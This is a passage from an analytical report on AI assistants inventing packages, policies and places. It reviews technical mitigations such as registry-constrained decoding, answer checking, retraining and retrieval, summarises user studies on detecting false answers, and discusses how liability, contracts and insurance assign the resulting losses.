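PackMonitor is a program that watches the model's output for an install command. Once one appears, and before the model picks each token, the program sets to zero the probability of every token that could not lead to a listed name. If the list contained only "pandas", "pillow" and "requests", a name that began with "p" could continue only with "a" or "i", and after "pan" only "das" would remain. The model can end the name only when it matches a full name on the list. The real list had 706,618 names from PyPI, which the program stores in a form it can search quickly.

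In a separate test, five small models invented 3 to 8 percent of the packages they recommended without PackMonitor's check, and none with it. The check made answers take 7 to 28 percent longer, adding at most about 0.6 seconds. The models' scores on a standard coding test did not change, but its short functions seldom need a package, so the scores are weak evidence of the quality of the recommendations.

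The zero is true almost by definition, since the model cannot write an unlisted name in the one place that PackMonitor controls. But the method does not make the model better at identifying the right package. Four of the five models recommended nearly as many packages as before, so they presumably replaced invented names with real ones. The tests do not show whether these substitutes suited the task. An airline's chatbot with the same restriction could mention only real fare rules, but it might give an unrelated rule to a passenger who asked about a nonexistent discount. The program would also have to let the chatbot name no rule.

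Liu and colleagues applied PackMonitor only to Python install commands in a chat. They did not apply it to the files that list a project's required packages, or test it on agents. PackMonitor would also let through any malicious package on the list. A shorter list of trusted packages would prevent that, but it would exclude good new packages until someone added them.

#### Checking the finished answer

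Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, let a small Llama model answer freely and then checked each package it named. If PyPI had no such package, their program rejected the name. If the package existed, a classifier judged whether it looked genuine, mostly by how many maintainers the package listed and whether it linked to a page on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. After a rejection, the model tried once more, and if that failed too, a larger Llama model took over.

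The test used 300 prompts, about a third of them meant to provoke an invented name. The first answer passed in 186 cases, the retry passed in 28 more, and the larger model's answer passed in another 14, for a total of 228, or 76 percent. The other 72 answers would have reached the programmer with a warning not to install. The retries used a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. Spracklen's team had found that higher temperatures produce more invented packages, so retries at a lower temperature might have passed more often.

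The classifier made 90 of the 179 rejections, all for packages that existed on PyPI. Raj and Sahu treat these packages as imitations of well-known projects, but a rejection doesn't prove that a package is malicious. More than half of the 90 rejections were for names that programs use to import well-known libraries, including 36 for Pillow's import name, so some of the rejected code may have been correct. The program checked its table of import names only when PyPI had no package of that name. This order was deliberate, because otherwise an attacker could register an import name and avoid the classifier.

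Hillah and colleagues faced the same uncertainty. Their check of package details raised ten extra alarms in 1,734 pieces of code, all about two registered packages, neither of which they could show to be malicious. They gave each alarm a probability of about 30 percent instead of a yes or no. A company could then block packages above a chosen probability and have a person review the rest.

#### Retraining against the registry

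Retraining does not have to cause the loss of coding ability that the table shows for DeepSeek-Coder. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) had models write code and looked up every package the models named. They then trained each model to make the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of its text close to what it would have written before. Once a prompt stopped producing invented names, the model reworded it and the process began again.

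In a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of invented packages fell from 21.2 to 2.6 percent, and the average coding score rose from 67.0 to 68.6. In a model with 16 billion parameters, the share fell from 27.8 to 6.1 percent, but the model lost about four points on the coding tests. The test prompts were new to the models but were variants of the 20 prompts used in training, so results on unrelated tasks could be worse.

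If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the lookup counts it as real and retraining makes the model recommend it more often. Churilov's 1 percent suggests this would be rare, and a developer could reduce the risk by leaving recently created packages out of the training.

#### Retrieval

Retrieval, unlike PackMonitor, leaves the model free to invent a name. Djire and colleagues tested it on eight small models and four programming languages, giving the models descriptions of real packages from the registry before they answered. On average, the share of invented packages fell from 29.7 to 18.1 percent. It fell by 23 percentage points for Ruby and 25 for Rust, but rose by 13 for JavaScript, where seven of the eight models did worse with retrieval than without it. One of Google's small Gemma models went from 34 to 61 percent. The researchers suspect that the JavaScript index, or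 the way they searched it, caused the increase.

Some prompts also contained made-up package names, as happens when a user asks for help with something that doesn't exist. With these prompts, the share of invented packages rose by up to 45 percentage points and reached between 81 and 95 percent for Ruby. Retrieval and self-checking worked better than methods that only change how the model picks its tokens, but did not solve the problem.

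The court in Hangzhou accepted retrieval as one of the measures that showed the developer had taken care. But these results suggest that adding retrieval can make answers worse, so a claimant could also reasonably ask the company for a comparison of its answers before and after.

### Where else a lookup could work

A register is useful for this check only if it is complete and outsiders can't add entries to it. Otherwise, a real option may be missing from the register, or an invented one may be listed. Package registries are complete, but outsiders can add entries to them.

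A program can check a web address much as it checks a package, by requesting the page and seeing whether it loads. But anyone can buy an unused domain name, and Spracklen and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit any predictable made-up reference to an outside resource, including a web address. A page that loads may also not belong to the business the user wanted.

Automatic checks work better for statutes than for software packages, because only a legislature can add a statute and many governments publish theirs in full. If an assistant cites section 40 of an act that has 35 sections, a lookup will show that the section does not exist. But a lookup cannot show whether a real section gives a tenant the remedy the assistant described. Lawyers have already been caught making a similar error, citing real cases with invented quotations.

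A company's own policies could be the best suited to an automatic check, because only the company can add to them and it can decide that anything missing from its list is not a policy. Unlike the word filter in the Hamm case, such a list would also cover invented policies that nobody had thought of.

But checking that a policy exists does not show whether the chatbot has described its terms correctly. Air Canada did offer bereavement fares, so an existence check would have approved the answer that misled Jake Moffatt, which was wrong only about when passengers could apply. The retraining method in *LLM Ghostbusters* has the same limit, because it needs a distinct name to correct and cannot deal with an error spread across a clause. Displaying the rule's exact wording would prevent the chatbot from changing it, although the chatbot might still choose the wrong rule.

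Retrieval from company documents is a looser version of this, since the model restates the rule in its own words. The search may return an old version of the rule or the rule for another kind of ticket. The model may drop a condition, or make up a rule when the search finds nothing. A registry lookup would catch none of these mistakes. To measure the remaining errors, the company would have to compare a sample of answers with its documents sentence by sentence, including answers to questions about policies it doesn't have.

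Menu settings are harder for outsiders to check. An app's maker could generate a list of every menu and setting in each version for its support chatbot to check against. ChatGPT could not do the same for most apps unless their makers published these lists.

Local services have no complete register. Company registers include firms that have stopped trading, while online maps miss many small ones. Suppose an assistant names 100 local businesses, of which 95 are real, and a directory lists 80 percent of the real ones. A check against the directory would reject all five invented businesses along with 19 real ones, so about four out of five rejections would be wrong. A check against a complete register would reject only the five. The assistant could still pass on the unlisted names, noting that it found no listing, and let the user decide whether to telephone first.

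## Whether users can tell an invented option from a real one

When a program can't confirm that a business exists, it can pass on the name with a note saying so and let the user decide. Most assistants add no such note, so users have to judge from the answer itself or check other sources. Researchers have tested how well people do both, mostly with quiz questions.

### How convincing false answers are

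Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, showed 560 Americans language models' answers to general questions about subjects such as health and law. A third of the answers were true, a third contained a minor falsehood and a third a major one. On average, people who saw only the question and answer rated the accuracy of true answers at 3.98 out of 5, those with minor falsehoods at 3.66 and those with major ones at 3.01, the middle of the scale. Many invented options resemble the minor falsehoods because the rest of the answer is mostly correct, as it was with Soundslice.

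People's decisions show the same weakness. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 Americans eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an assistant's answer before giving their own. When the assistant answered in a single sentence, participants' final answers agreed with it 78 percent of the time if it was wrong and 67 percent if it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the false answers probably sounded more plausible than the true ones. Some participants would have given the same wrong answer without the assistant, so 78 percent overstates its influence. But invented options also tend to be plausible, because a model builds them from likely words.

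*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kaate's team that is closer to the case of invented options. People questioned an AI-generated persona, a fictional customer that companies use in product research, and some of their questions were unanswerable. The persona made up an answer 52 percent of the time, and users accepted it in more than half of those cases.

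In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 percent of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and more than half of those recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. An invented menu path can be as neat and specific as a real one, so people who rely on poor quality as a sign would miss it. People also can't report errors they never noticed, and one participant said, "I can't rule out being affected".

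### When the assistant admits doubt

An assistant can help users by showing how sure it is, provided its stated confidence is accurate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews several experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that users overestimated how much the models knew. When the wording of the answers matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's answers.

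A model's stated confidence can also mislead users. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,364 people in which those who saw a model's answers along with its stated confidence seemed to become much more confident in their own answers. Similarly, a passenger may become surer of an invented refund rule if the model sounds sure of it.

Users also dislike refusals. In a 2026 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, 599 Americans each rated 18 answers. On average, they rated false answers about 0.8 points lower than true ones for accuracy on a five-point scale, but they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. A refusal without a reason scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. The score rose to 1.9 when the assistant refused only two questions and gave a reason, such as conflicting information. When it refused four,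 giving a reason made no significant difference.

However, the participants had nothing to lose from a false answer and had not chosen the questions. Someone who had just driven to Weldborough might have preferred a refusal. But developers often collect ratings before anyone has acted on an answer, and such ratings could teach a model to guess.

Nahar and colleagues also found that an assistant's refusals did not make people trust its other answers more. But half of the answers it gave were false no matter how often it refused, so participants had no reason to trust an assistant that refused more often. The finding therefore doesn't show that users ignore refusals when they make the remaining answers more reliable.

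### Standing warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording of OpenAI's warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Half of them also saw the warning, displayed prominently. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent without it.

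This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The students seldom took the advice in either group, so a warning could not have made them much more cautious. The estimate is also imprecise, since the results are compatible with a warning halving the odds of switching or more than doubling them.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Blanchard and colleagues describe one in which Bo's team gave 400 people logic problems and numerical estimates, with advice from a model that was sometimes wrong. A permanent disclaimer was one of three measures that reduced reliance on bad advice in at least some versions of the test. But the measures generally did not help people tell good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after making a poor choice. Spearing's team found that warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but did not reduce the influence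 of particular falsehoods. In an earlier study, however, Nahar's team found that warnings did help people tell false answers from true ones.

More specific warnings look promising. In three kinds of task, people caught more of an AI system's errors when Cabrera's team told them where it tended to fail. This supports Willison's proposal for tips that depend on the question. A support assistant could warn that it often gets the menus of little-known apps wrong, so users would know when checking is worth their time.

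Most people already know the general risk. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. A majority thought that generative AI at least sometimes "makes up things that don't exist". Respondents preferred reminders to verify results over statements that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know how to check. These preferences suggest that repeating the general risk adds little, though they are not evidence of how people would act.

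### How often people check

Kelley and colleagues also asked whether people check AI results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75 percent said they did so at least sometimes, and 13 percent said always. A quarter of them described comparing the results with other sources. About one in nine said they check when something looks suspicious, which would not catch a plausible invention.

Browsing records suggest far less checking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI summary. When a summary appeared, people clicked a link in it on 1 percent of visits and an ordinary search result on 8 percent. Without a summary, they clicked a result on 15 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits with a summary and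 16 percent without one.

The summaries may not have caused these differences, because they appear more often for longer searches and for questions. Not every search needs checking, and someone who did check might have run another search or telephoned instead of clicking a link. The survey and the browsing data could both be accurate, because a person who checks "sometimes" may still leave most links unopened.

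Kim and colleagues put sources directly below some of their assistant's answers, which made checking easy. The table shows how often people agreed with the assistant and how often they opened at least one source.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Opened a source when it was right | Opened a source when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | | |
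| Explanation | 78% | 83% | | |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 28% | 28% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 25% | 22% |

People opened sources no more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so the false answers evidently did not make them suspicious. Having sources still helped them somewhat, but an explanation made them more likely to agree with the answer, whether it was right or wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that people relied more on an AI system, and missed more of its errors, when it explained its answers than when they had only the document to check against.

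Asking the assistant again is also a weak check. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in an assistant's answers while 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. The participants who relied most on the assistant often copied whole paragraphs. Some of them hesitated over a false claim and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the claim anyway. The researchers had told participants to use the assistant and set a time limit, which may have encouraged them to rely on it.

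### Why a failed search proves little

Searching the web helps people recognise false answers to ordinary questions. In the 2025 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, some participants saw Google results beside the answer and others ran a search themselves. Both groups rated minor falsehoods at about 3.4 for accuracy, compared with 3.66 without a search. But about 91 percent of the searches turned up a correct answer, whereas someone who looks up an invented setting will rarely find a page that says it doesn't exist. They will probably find nothing, which also happens with real settings that nobody has written about.

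Suppose 5 percent of the options an assistant suggests are invented, and a short search finds a real option 80 percent of the time and never appears to find an invented one. Of 1,000 suggestions, 50 are invented and 950 are real. The search misses 190 of the real ones, so it fails 240 times in all, and only 50 of those failures concern invented options. The chance that an option is invented after a failed search is therefore

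0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 21%

Someone who gives up after one failed search would abandon a real option about four times in five. A second search with the same 80 percent chance of finding a real option would succeed in 152 of the 240 cases, or 63 percent, so searching again is often worth a few more minutes. If the second search also fails, the chance that the option is invented rises to 57 percent, and after a third failure, to 87 percent.

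Those later figures hold only if each search is independent of the last. Typing similar words into the same search engine isn't independent, because whatever hid the option the first time will probably hide it again. Phoning the business is a better second check, and a nearly complete register is better still. If the register lists 99 percent of real options, a single failed lookup raises the chance that the option is invented to 84 percent, so a lawyer who can't find a case in Westlaw should stop looking.

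It can be reasonable to keep searching for an option but not to pay for it yet. If there is a 21 percent chance that a canyon does not exist, a traveller who spends €140 on transport to it has an expected loss of about €29, before counting the danger, while a phone call to confirm that it exists costs much less.

A search can also seem to confirm that an invented option exists. Anyone who looked up Weldborough Hot Springs might have found the tour company's article. As more AI-written pages repeat an invention, finding it in a search becomes weaker evidence that it is real.

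### When the mistake comes to light

Users don't always need to check beforehand, because trying some options is itself a cheap test.

| Invented option | How the user finds out | What it has cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Menu setting | It isn't on the screen | Usually a few minutes |
| Software package nobody has registered | The install command fails | A minute |
| Telephone number for a business | A stranger answers | A call, and the stranger's time |
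| Restaurant discount | Staff refuse to honour it | A trip to the restaurant |
| Hot spring | There is nothing there | Fuel and part of a holiday |
| Festival | There is no event | Flights and a hotel |
| Refund rule | The company rejects the claim | The price of the ticket |
| Legal remedy | A court or official rejects it | Perhaps a missed deadline |
| Doctor's specialist title | Perhaps never | The fee, and perhaps a poor result |

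An invented menu setting can waste a user's afternoon if they assume it is in another version of the app and keep looking for it. It can also do harm if they change real settings while following the instructions.

An invented refund rule is much harder to test than an invented software package. The passenger has to buy the ticket before claiming the refund, and usually can't get the money back if the airline rejects the claim. A package becomes just as hard to test once an attacker has registered its name.

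How much people lose by acting on an invented option can depend heavily on whether they check it before spending money. A traveller who tries to contact a recommended festival before booking a flight loses only a few minutes if the festival doesn't exist. Assistants could suggest a free way to confirm an option before any step that costs money.

### Expertise, urgency and other help

Expertise helps people check an answer, but it doesn't reliably protect people who don't check. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 percent did. Those who received advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound advice.

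The medical students in the warning experiment seldom changed their diagnosis, perhaps because they had committed to it before they saw ChatGPT's advice. A user could likewise look at an app's menus, or guess the airline's rule, before asking an assistant. This would only help someone who knows enough to form an opinion.

Careful thinking does not make up for a lack of knowledge. In Nahar and colleagues' search experiment, people who enjoy difficult thinking rated major falsehoods lower than other people did, but they did not rate minor ones lower. They were also more confident in their ratings in general, even where they were no better at spotting errors.

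Laypeople may also fail to benefit from good advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean's team in which 1,298 people used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The participants identified a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time, although the models working alone did so 94.9 percent of the time. People who used their usual sources did at least as well as those who used the models. Telling users to trust assistants less would not solve this problem.

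Several people in Kelley and colleagues' survey said they skipped checking because they used AI to save time, and one called checking "an extra step". That is reasonable for a dinner recipe. It is more dangerous for someone who, like Jake Moffatt, has to book a flight on the day a relative dies, but that person also has less time to check, so not making three searches is easier to excuse.

The people who most need an assistant may have nobody else to ask. Purohit and Heuer note that low-income regions have about one mental health professional per 100,000 people, compared with 60 in high-income countries. Their interviewees in Britain valued language models partly because help was immediate. Similarly, if an assistant invents a legal remedy for a tenant who can't afford a solicitor, advising the tenant to consult a professional won't help much.

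### What counts as reasonable reliance

A court deciding whether a user reasonably relied on an answer asks what a sensible person would have done, even if most people might be more careless. The experiments are still relevant to what a sensible person could have noticed. People often accept fluent false answers, so it would be harsh to call a user careless just for failing to recognise one. It is fairer to ask whether the user had an easy and reliable way to check, such as calling the hotel in Weldborough, before spending money or taking a risk.

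On that test, a customer who asks a company's own chatbot about its refund policy has a strong case, because the company is the obvious source to check. Air Canada could point out that its chatbot linked to the correct rule, but participants in Kim and colleagues' study left the sources unopened at least 72 percent of the time, so a company should expect many customers not to follow a link. A link is therefore a poor safeguard against a false statement beside it, though this doesn't excuse every customer who ignores the link, especially one about to spend thousands.

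The experiments partly support the German courts, which rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. They give less support to the Hangzhou court's reliance on general warnings. A company could still cite Kelley and colleagues' survey to argue that its users know AI invents things and say they check, but that argument is reasonable only when the stakes are high and checking is easy.

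None of this research directly measures how people treat an invented refund rule or walking route. Most of the experiments used quiz or exam questions with a correct answer, and participants risked none of their own money. Real customers might check more because they have more to lose, or less because the answer appears under a company's logo. Blanchard and colleagues found few field studies of organisations' own assistants and no study that compared different kinds of content, so nobody knows whether people are more suspicious of a telephone number than of a refund rule.

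The few studies with practical tasks only partly fill this gap. Liu and colleagues ran their trip-planning task under laboratory conditions. In another study, people chose cars using either a language model or ordinary search, and they found the model more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. There seems to be no experiment in which people had to find out whether suggested options existed when some were real but hard to find. Such a test could measure how long people search, when they give up and how much they spend first.

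### Whom users blame

Researchers have barely studied whom people blame for an invented option. In the closest study, *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a neutral answer and a manipulative one that used tactics such as flattery or simulated authority. Some participants held companies and developers responsible, while others blamed the model or the users themselves. Many thought the responsibility was shared or unclear. People might judge an invented option differently from manipulation because it can look like an honest mistake, and 34 people are too few to show how common each opinion is.

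Some users accept responsibility for their own work, such as one of Kelley and colleagues' respondents, who always checked because "I am responsible for the results". Someone who sends a report to a client may well feel that way, but the remark is weak evidence about a customer who has asked an airline about its own fares.

People often blame someone other than whoever ought to pay. Customers shouted at the staff of Stefanina's over discounts that Google had invented, presumably because the staff were in front of them. Some people may blame the model, which has no money and cannot be held liable in court. Others blame themselves and are unlikely to ask for their money back, even when a company owes it to them.

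## Who can prevent or absorb the loss most cheaply

The staff at Stefanina's took the blame for discounts that Google invented and they could not have prevented. Economists who study law would start by asking who could have prevented the loss, and at what cost. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argues that, in accidents and similar cases, efficiency favours putting the costs on the party that "can most cheaply avoid them". The aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

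Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain the principle as a substitute for a bargain. If an airline and its passengers could negotiate for free, they would agree that whoever could most cheaply stop an AI assistant from inventing refund rules should do so. But they never discuss it, so a court puts the loss on that party, which gives it a reason to prevent the error.

Sometimes nobody knows who can prevent or absorb the loss most cheaply. Calabresi and Melamed would then put the cost on whoever can most easily get the right party to act. An airline that pays for its chatbot's made-up answers can demand a better model from its supplier or switch to another, while a passenger can do neither.

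### A sunken barge and the Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York after a tug's crew had adjusted its ropes. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody was on board to notice the leak.

The judge was Learned Hand, who had decided the earlier case about tugboat radios. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the injury it would cause, L. Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

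B < P × L

A user can make the same comparison to decide when an answer is worth checking. Hand applied it to the barge's owner, which was claiming compensation for its loss. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking because it should have had someone on board during working hours. Under the formula, a passenger who ignores a link can therefore be at fault, as can an airline that never tested its chatbot.

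Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that precautions seldom remove a risk completely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Courts also rarely have these numbers, as Moffatt's case showed. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) proposed that a court should decide only who was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result. That party would then bear the loss, whatever it had decided.

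### A worked example with a company's own assistant

The following figures are illustrative. A company's assistant gives 1,000,000 answers, each naming an option such as a refund or a discount. Four percent of the options, or 40,000, are invented. Customers act on 5 percent of those, or 2,000, and lose £40 each time, for a total of £80,000.

The company could check its own list of policies to confirm that each recommended option exists. This would cost £0.01 an answer, or £10,000 for all one million answers, and prevent 90 percent of the loss. Customers would need two minutes to check each answer, which at £0.25 a minute would cost £500,000 in total. The table is based on the assumptions that customers' own checks never fail and that customers act on real options as often as on invented ones.

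| Who checks | Cost of checking | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £80,000 | £80,000 |
| The company, every answer | £10,000 | £8,000 | £18,000 |
| Customers, every answer | £500,000 | £0 | £500,000 |
| Customers, only before acting | £25,000 | £0 | £25,000 |

For each answer, the company's check costs 1p and prevents 7.2p of expected loss, so under the Hand formula the company would be negligent if it skipped the check. The £500,000 figure overstates the cost of making customers responsible, because they need to check only the 50,000 answers they are about to act on. That would cost £25,000, which is not far above the company's total. The real gap is probably wider, because customers' checks sometimes fail, especially when a search finds nothing.

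The company's check also affects whether customers should check for themselves. If the company doesn't check, a customer about to act on an answer has a 4 percent chance of losing £40, an expected loss of £1.60, so checking is worth the 50p of time it takes. If the company does check, the chance falls to about 0.4 percent and the expected loss to 17p, so the customer should trust the answer unless more than about £120 is at stake.

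The result depends on several guesses. Four percent is close to the share of invented packages that Churilov measured, but nobody has measured the share of invented refund rules. If the model invented fewer than about 0.6 percent of its options, the check would cost more than it saved. The check might also reject real options, but if it rejected 1 percent of them, or 9,600, it would still be worthwhile unless each mistake cost a customer more than about £6.50.

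Whether a check is worth building also depends on scale. At the same rates, a clinic whose chatbot gave 10,000 such answers would cause losses of only £800, which would hardly pay for a programmer to build one. The firm that supplies chatbots to hundreds of clinics could build the check once and leave each clinic to fill in its own list.

### When the company pays less than the loss

Under fault-based liability, a company that runs the check has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining £8,000. It could therefore profit from an assistant that costs its customers more than it saves, like the airline that keeps its chatbot while passengers bear the losses. Strict liability would prevent this by making the company pay for those losses too.

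Weil considers this a central flaw in the Hand formula, but would still use the formula when the injured person chose to deal with the company. He wants stricter rules mainly for harm to outsiders, such as the Spanish engineer whose number the assistants gave out. But customers can't compare airlines by how often their chatbots invent rules, so their choice of airline is a weak reason to leave the loss with them.

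Schäfer and Schönenberger note that under strict liability, customers who are always fully compensated have no reason to take care. Their solution is to let the company pay less, or nothing, when the customer was careless.

Both kinds of liability work badly if few people claim. If only one customer in ten asks for the £40 back, the company expects to pay £8,000 without the check, so it will skip the £10,000 check even though it would spare customers £72,000. At least one in seven would have to claim before the check paid for itself. In theory a court could multiply the damages by ten to make up for the missing claims, and Schäfer and Schönenberger describe punitive damages that work this way. Many countries don't allow them, which makes actions by consumer associations, like the one in Hamm, more important for small losses.

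### A general assistant and a rare disaster

Now suppose that a general assistant gives a million answers naming walks, clinics or legal remedies anywhere in the world. One percent of the options are invented, and no complete register exists to check them against. Only 100 users are about to do something, such as walking into a remote canyon, that would be disastrous if the option were invented, and a disaster costs £20,000. On average, one of those 100 answers is invented, so the expected loss is £20,000.

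Looking places up in an incomplete directory still costs £10,000. If the lookup catches 30 percent of the invented places, it prevents only £6,000 of the loss, and it also rejects many real places. Asking all users to check would still cost £500,000. But if the 100 people at risk each spent 20 minutes calling a local guide, the calls would take £500 worth of their time. If the calls prevented 80 percent of the loss, they would save £16,000.

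Users can now take the cheapest precaution, but they have to realise that they need it. Suppose only 20 of the 100 would call without being told. For £2,000, the developer could make the assistant recognise dangerous plans and suggest whom to call, and 60 would then call. The prompt and the 40 extra calls would together cost £2,200 and prevent another £6,400 of the loss. Under the Hand formula, a developer that left out the prompt would be negligent, and so would a hiker who ignored it.

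These results could easily change because nobody knows how often such disasters happen. If they happened five times per million answers instead of once, even the poor directory would prevent £30,000 of the loss at a cost of £10,000, though it might still not be worth using because it would also reject real places.

### What developers promise the companies that use their models

A company that deploys a chatbot can agree with the model's developer on who pays for the chatbot's mistakes. The developer can give a warranty, a promise about the quality of the service. Either side can give an indemnity, a promise to cover the other's losses from certain claims, and they can cap what they owe each other.

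Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give businesses that build on Claude no warranty that its output is accurate. Anthropic excludes indirect losses and caps its liability at the fees the business paid in the previous 12 months. It indemnifies the business against claims that the service or its output infringed someone's intellectual property, but not against claims that an answer was false. The business must also tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. An airline using Claude would therefore have to tell passengers to check what its chatbot said about the airline's own refunds. The court in Hamm gave little weight to a similar argument about customers checking for themselves.

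In the May 2025 version of its agreement with businesses, OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation, but makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of the output. The customer must also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims over any application the customer builds. Liability is capped at 12 months' fees, but the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. If a passenger sued OpenAI over an airline's chatbot, the airline might have to cover the full cost, while its own claim against OpenAI would normally be limited to a year's fees. The cap remains in OpenAI's newer terms, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, its indemnity for output covers only intellectual property.

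If the company in the worked example had paid £5,000 in fees and then compensated every customer, it could recover at most £5,000 of the £80,000 under a cap of this kind. It would first have to show that the developer had broken a promise, which is difficult when the developer never promised accuracy.

This arrangement makes sense for invented refund rules because the company can check its own rules more cheaply than the developer can. A New York bill that exempts developers who license their models follows the same logic. But the contracts also leave the company with losses that only the developer could prevent, by training the model to guess less. The pressure on developers to do so then has to come from lost sales. That could work now that buyers can compare published hallucination rates, though a small clinic has little chance of negotiating a warranty.

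These contracts do not bind the passenger, who can still sue the developer where the law allows it. They also do little to protect businesses that an assistant describes incorrectly. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap the company's total liability to a merchant at $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify OpenAI.

### Insurance for AI mistakes

Preventing a loss is different from absorbing it. A £20,000 accident could ruin one hiker, but spread over a million answers it comes to 2p each. An insurer can spread losses this way for a company, but it usually makes the company pay the first part of each loss, since a fully insured company has less reason to be careful.

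Ordinary business policies may exclude such losses. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurance-data company Verisk drafted the clauses. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer AI exclusions of their own. Berkley's would exclude claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG told the newspaper it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

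General liability policies mainly cover injuries and property damage, so Verisk's clauses matter more for an injured hiker than for a passenger who has lost the price of a ticket. A company would normally rely on its professional liability insurance to cover a claim like the passenger's, but exclusions as broad as Berkley's could remove that coverage too.

Some insurers sell separate cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for companies facing claims over AI tools that underperform. According to the Financial Times, the policy pays only if the tool performed worse than expected, so one wrong answer is not enough. If an assistant invented 4 percent of its options when the insurer assessed it, and the rate has not changed, its owner might therefore receive nothing towards the £80,000.

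Insurers have good reason to be cautious about covering chatbot errors. They can absorb losses cheaply when only a few customers have accidents each year. But thousands of businesses use the same few models, and a faulty update to one model could make every chatbot built on it start inventing company policies on the same day.

### When nobody foresaw the invention

Even when everyone takes reasonable care, an assistant may invent a clinic that a sick person then travels to find. Nobody at the developer chose the clinic's name, and the developer, deployer and user did not know that the model would produce it. People usually deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control, and a model is not a person who can be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He argued that the more a system learns and behaves unpredictably, the harder it is to hold its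 designers or operators responsible for what it does.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) applies the idea to people who ask chatbots for personal advice. These users feel understood by a counsellor, but responsibility for the advice is spread among designers, providers, regulators and the users themselves.

One reply is that a person can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the exact accident. The owner of the barge *Anna C* did not know that a tanker's propeller would sink it, but did know that barges break loose. Developers warn in their terms that their models invent things, so they know about the risk when they release the models.

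*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay separate whether an AI system is a legal person from who answers for its conduct. Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds, by looking at what their people did. Gervais and Nay would similarly trace an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it. They suggest considering how far the system departed from its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged trust, how well anyone can explain its behaviour, and where it was deployed.

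California has adopted part of this approach. Under a law signed in October 2025, companies or people that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not foresee it, or share the fault with the claimant.

These replies show that the law can always find someone to pay, but not that the person deserves blame. Strict liability compensates the injured person without a finding of wrongdoing. A gap in blame remains only if the developer, the deployer and the user were all careful. No one is then to blame, just as no one is to blame for a storm, but someone still has to bear the loss. Slaughter and May explain that in English law, a loss without fault usually stays with the person who suffered it unless a contract or a special rule moves it. Calabresi and Melamed regard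 leaving it there as a choice by the state too, because the state protects the person who caused the loss from having to pay.

### The nearest human

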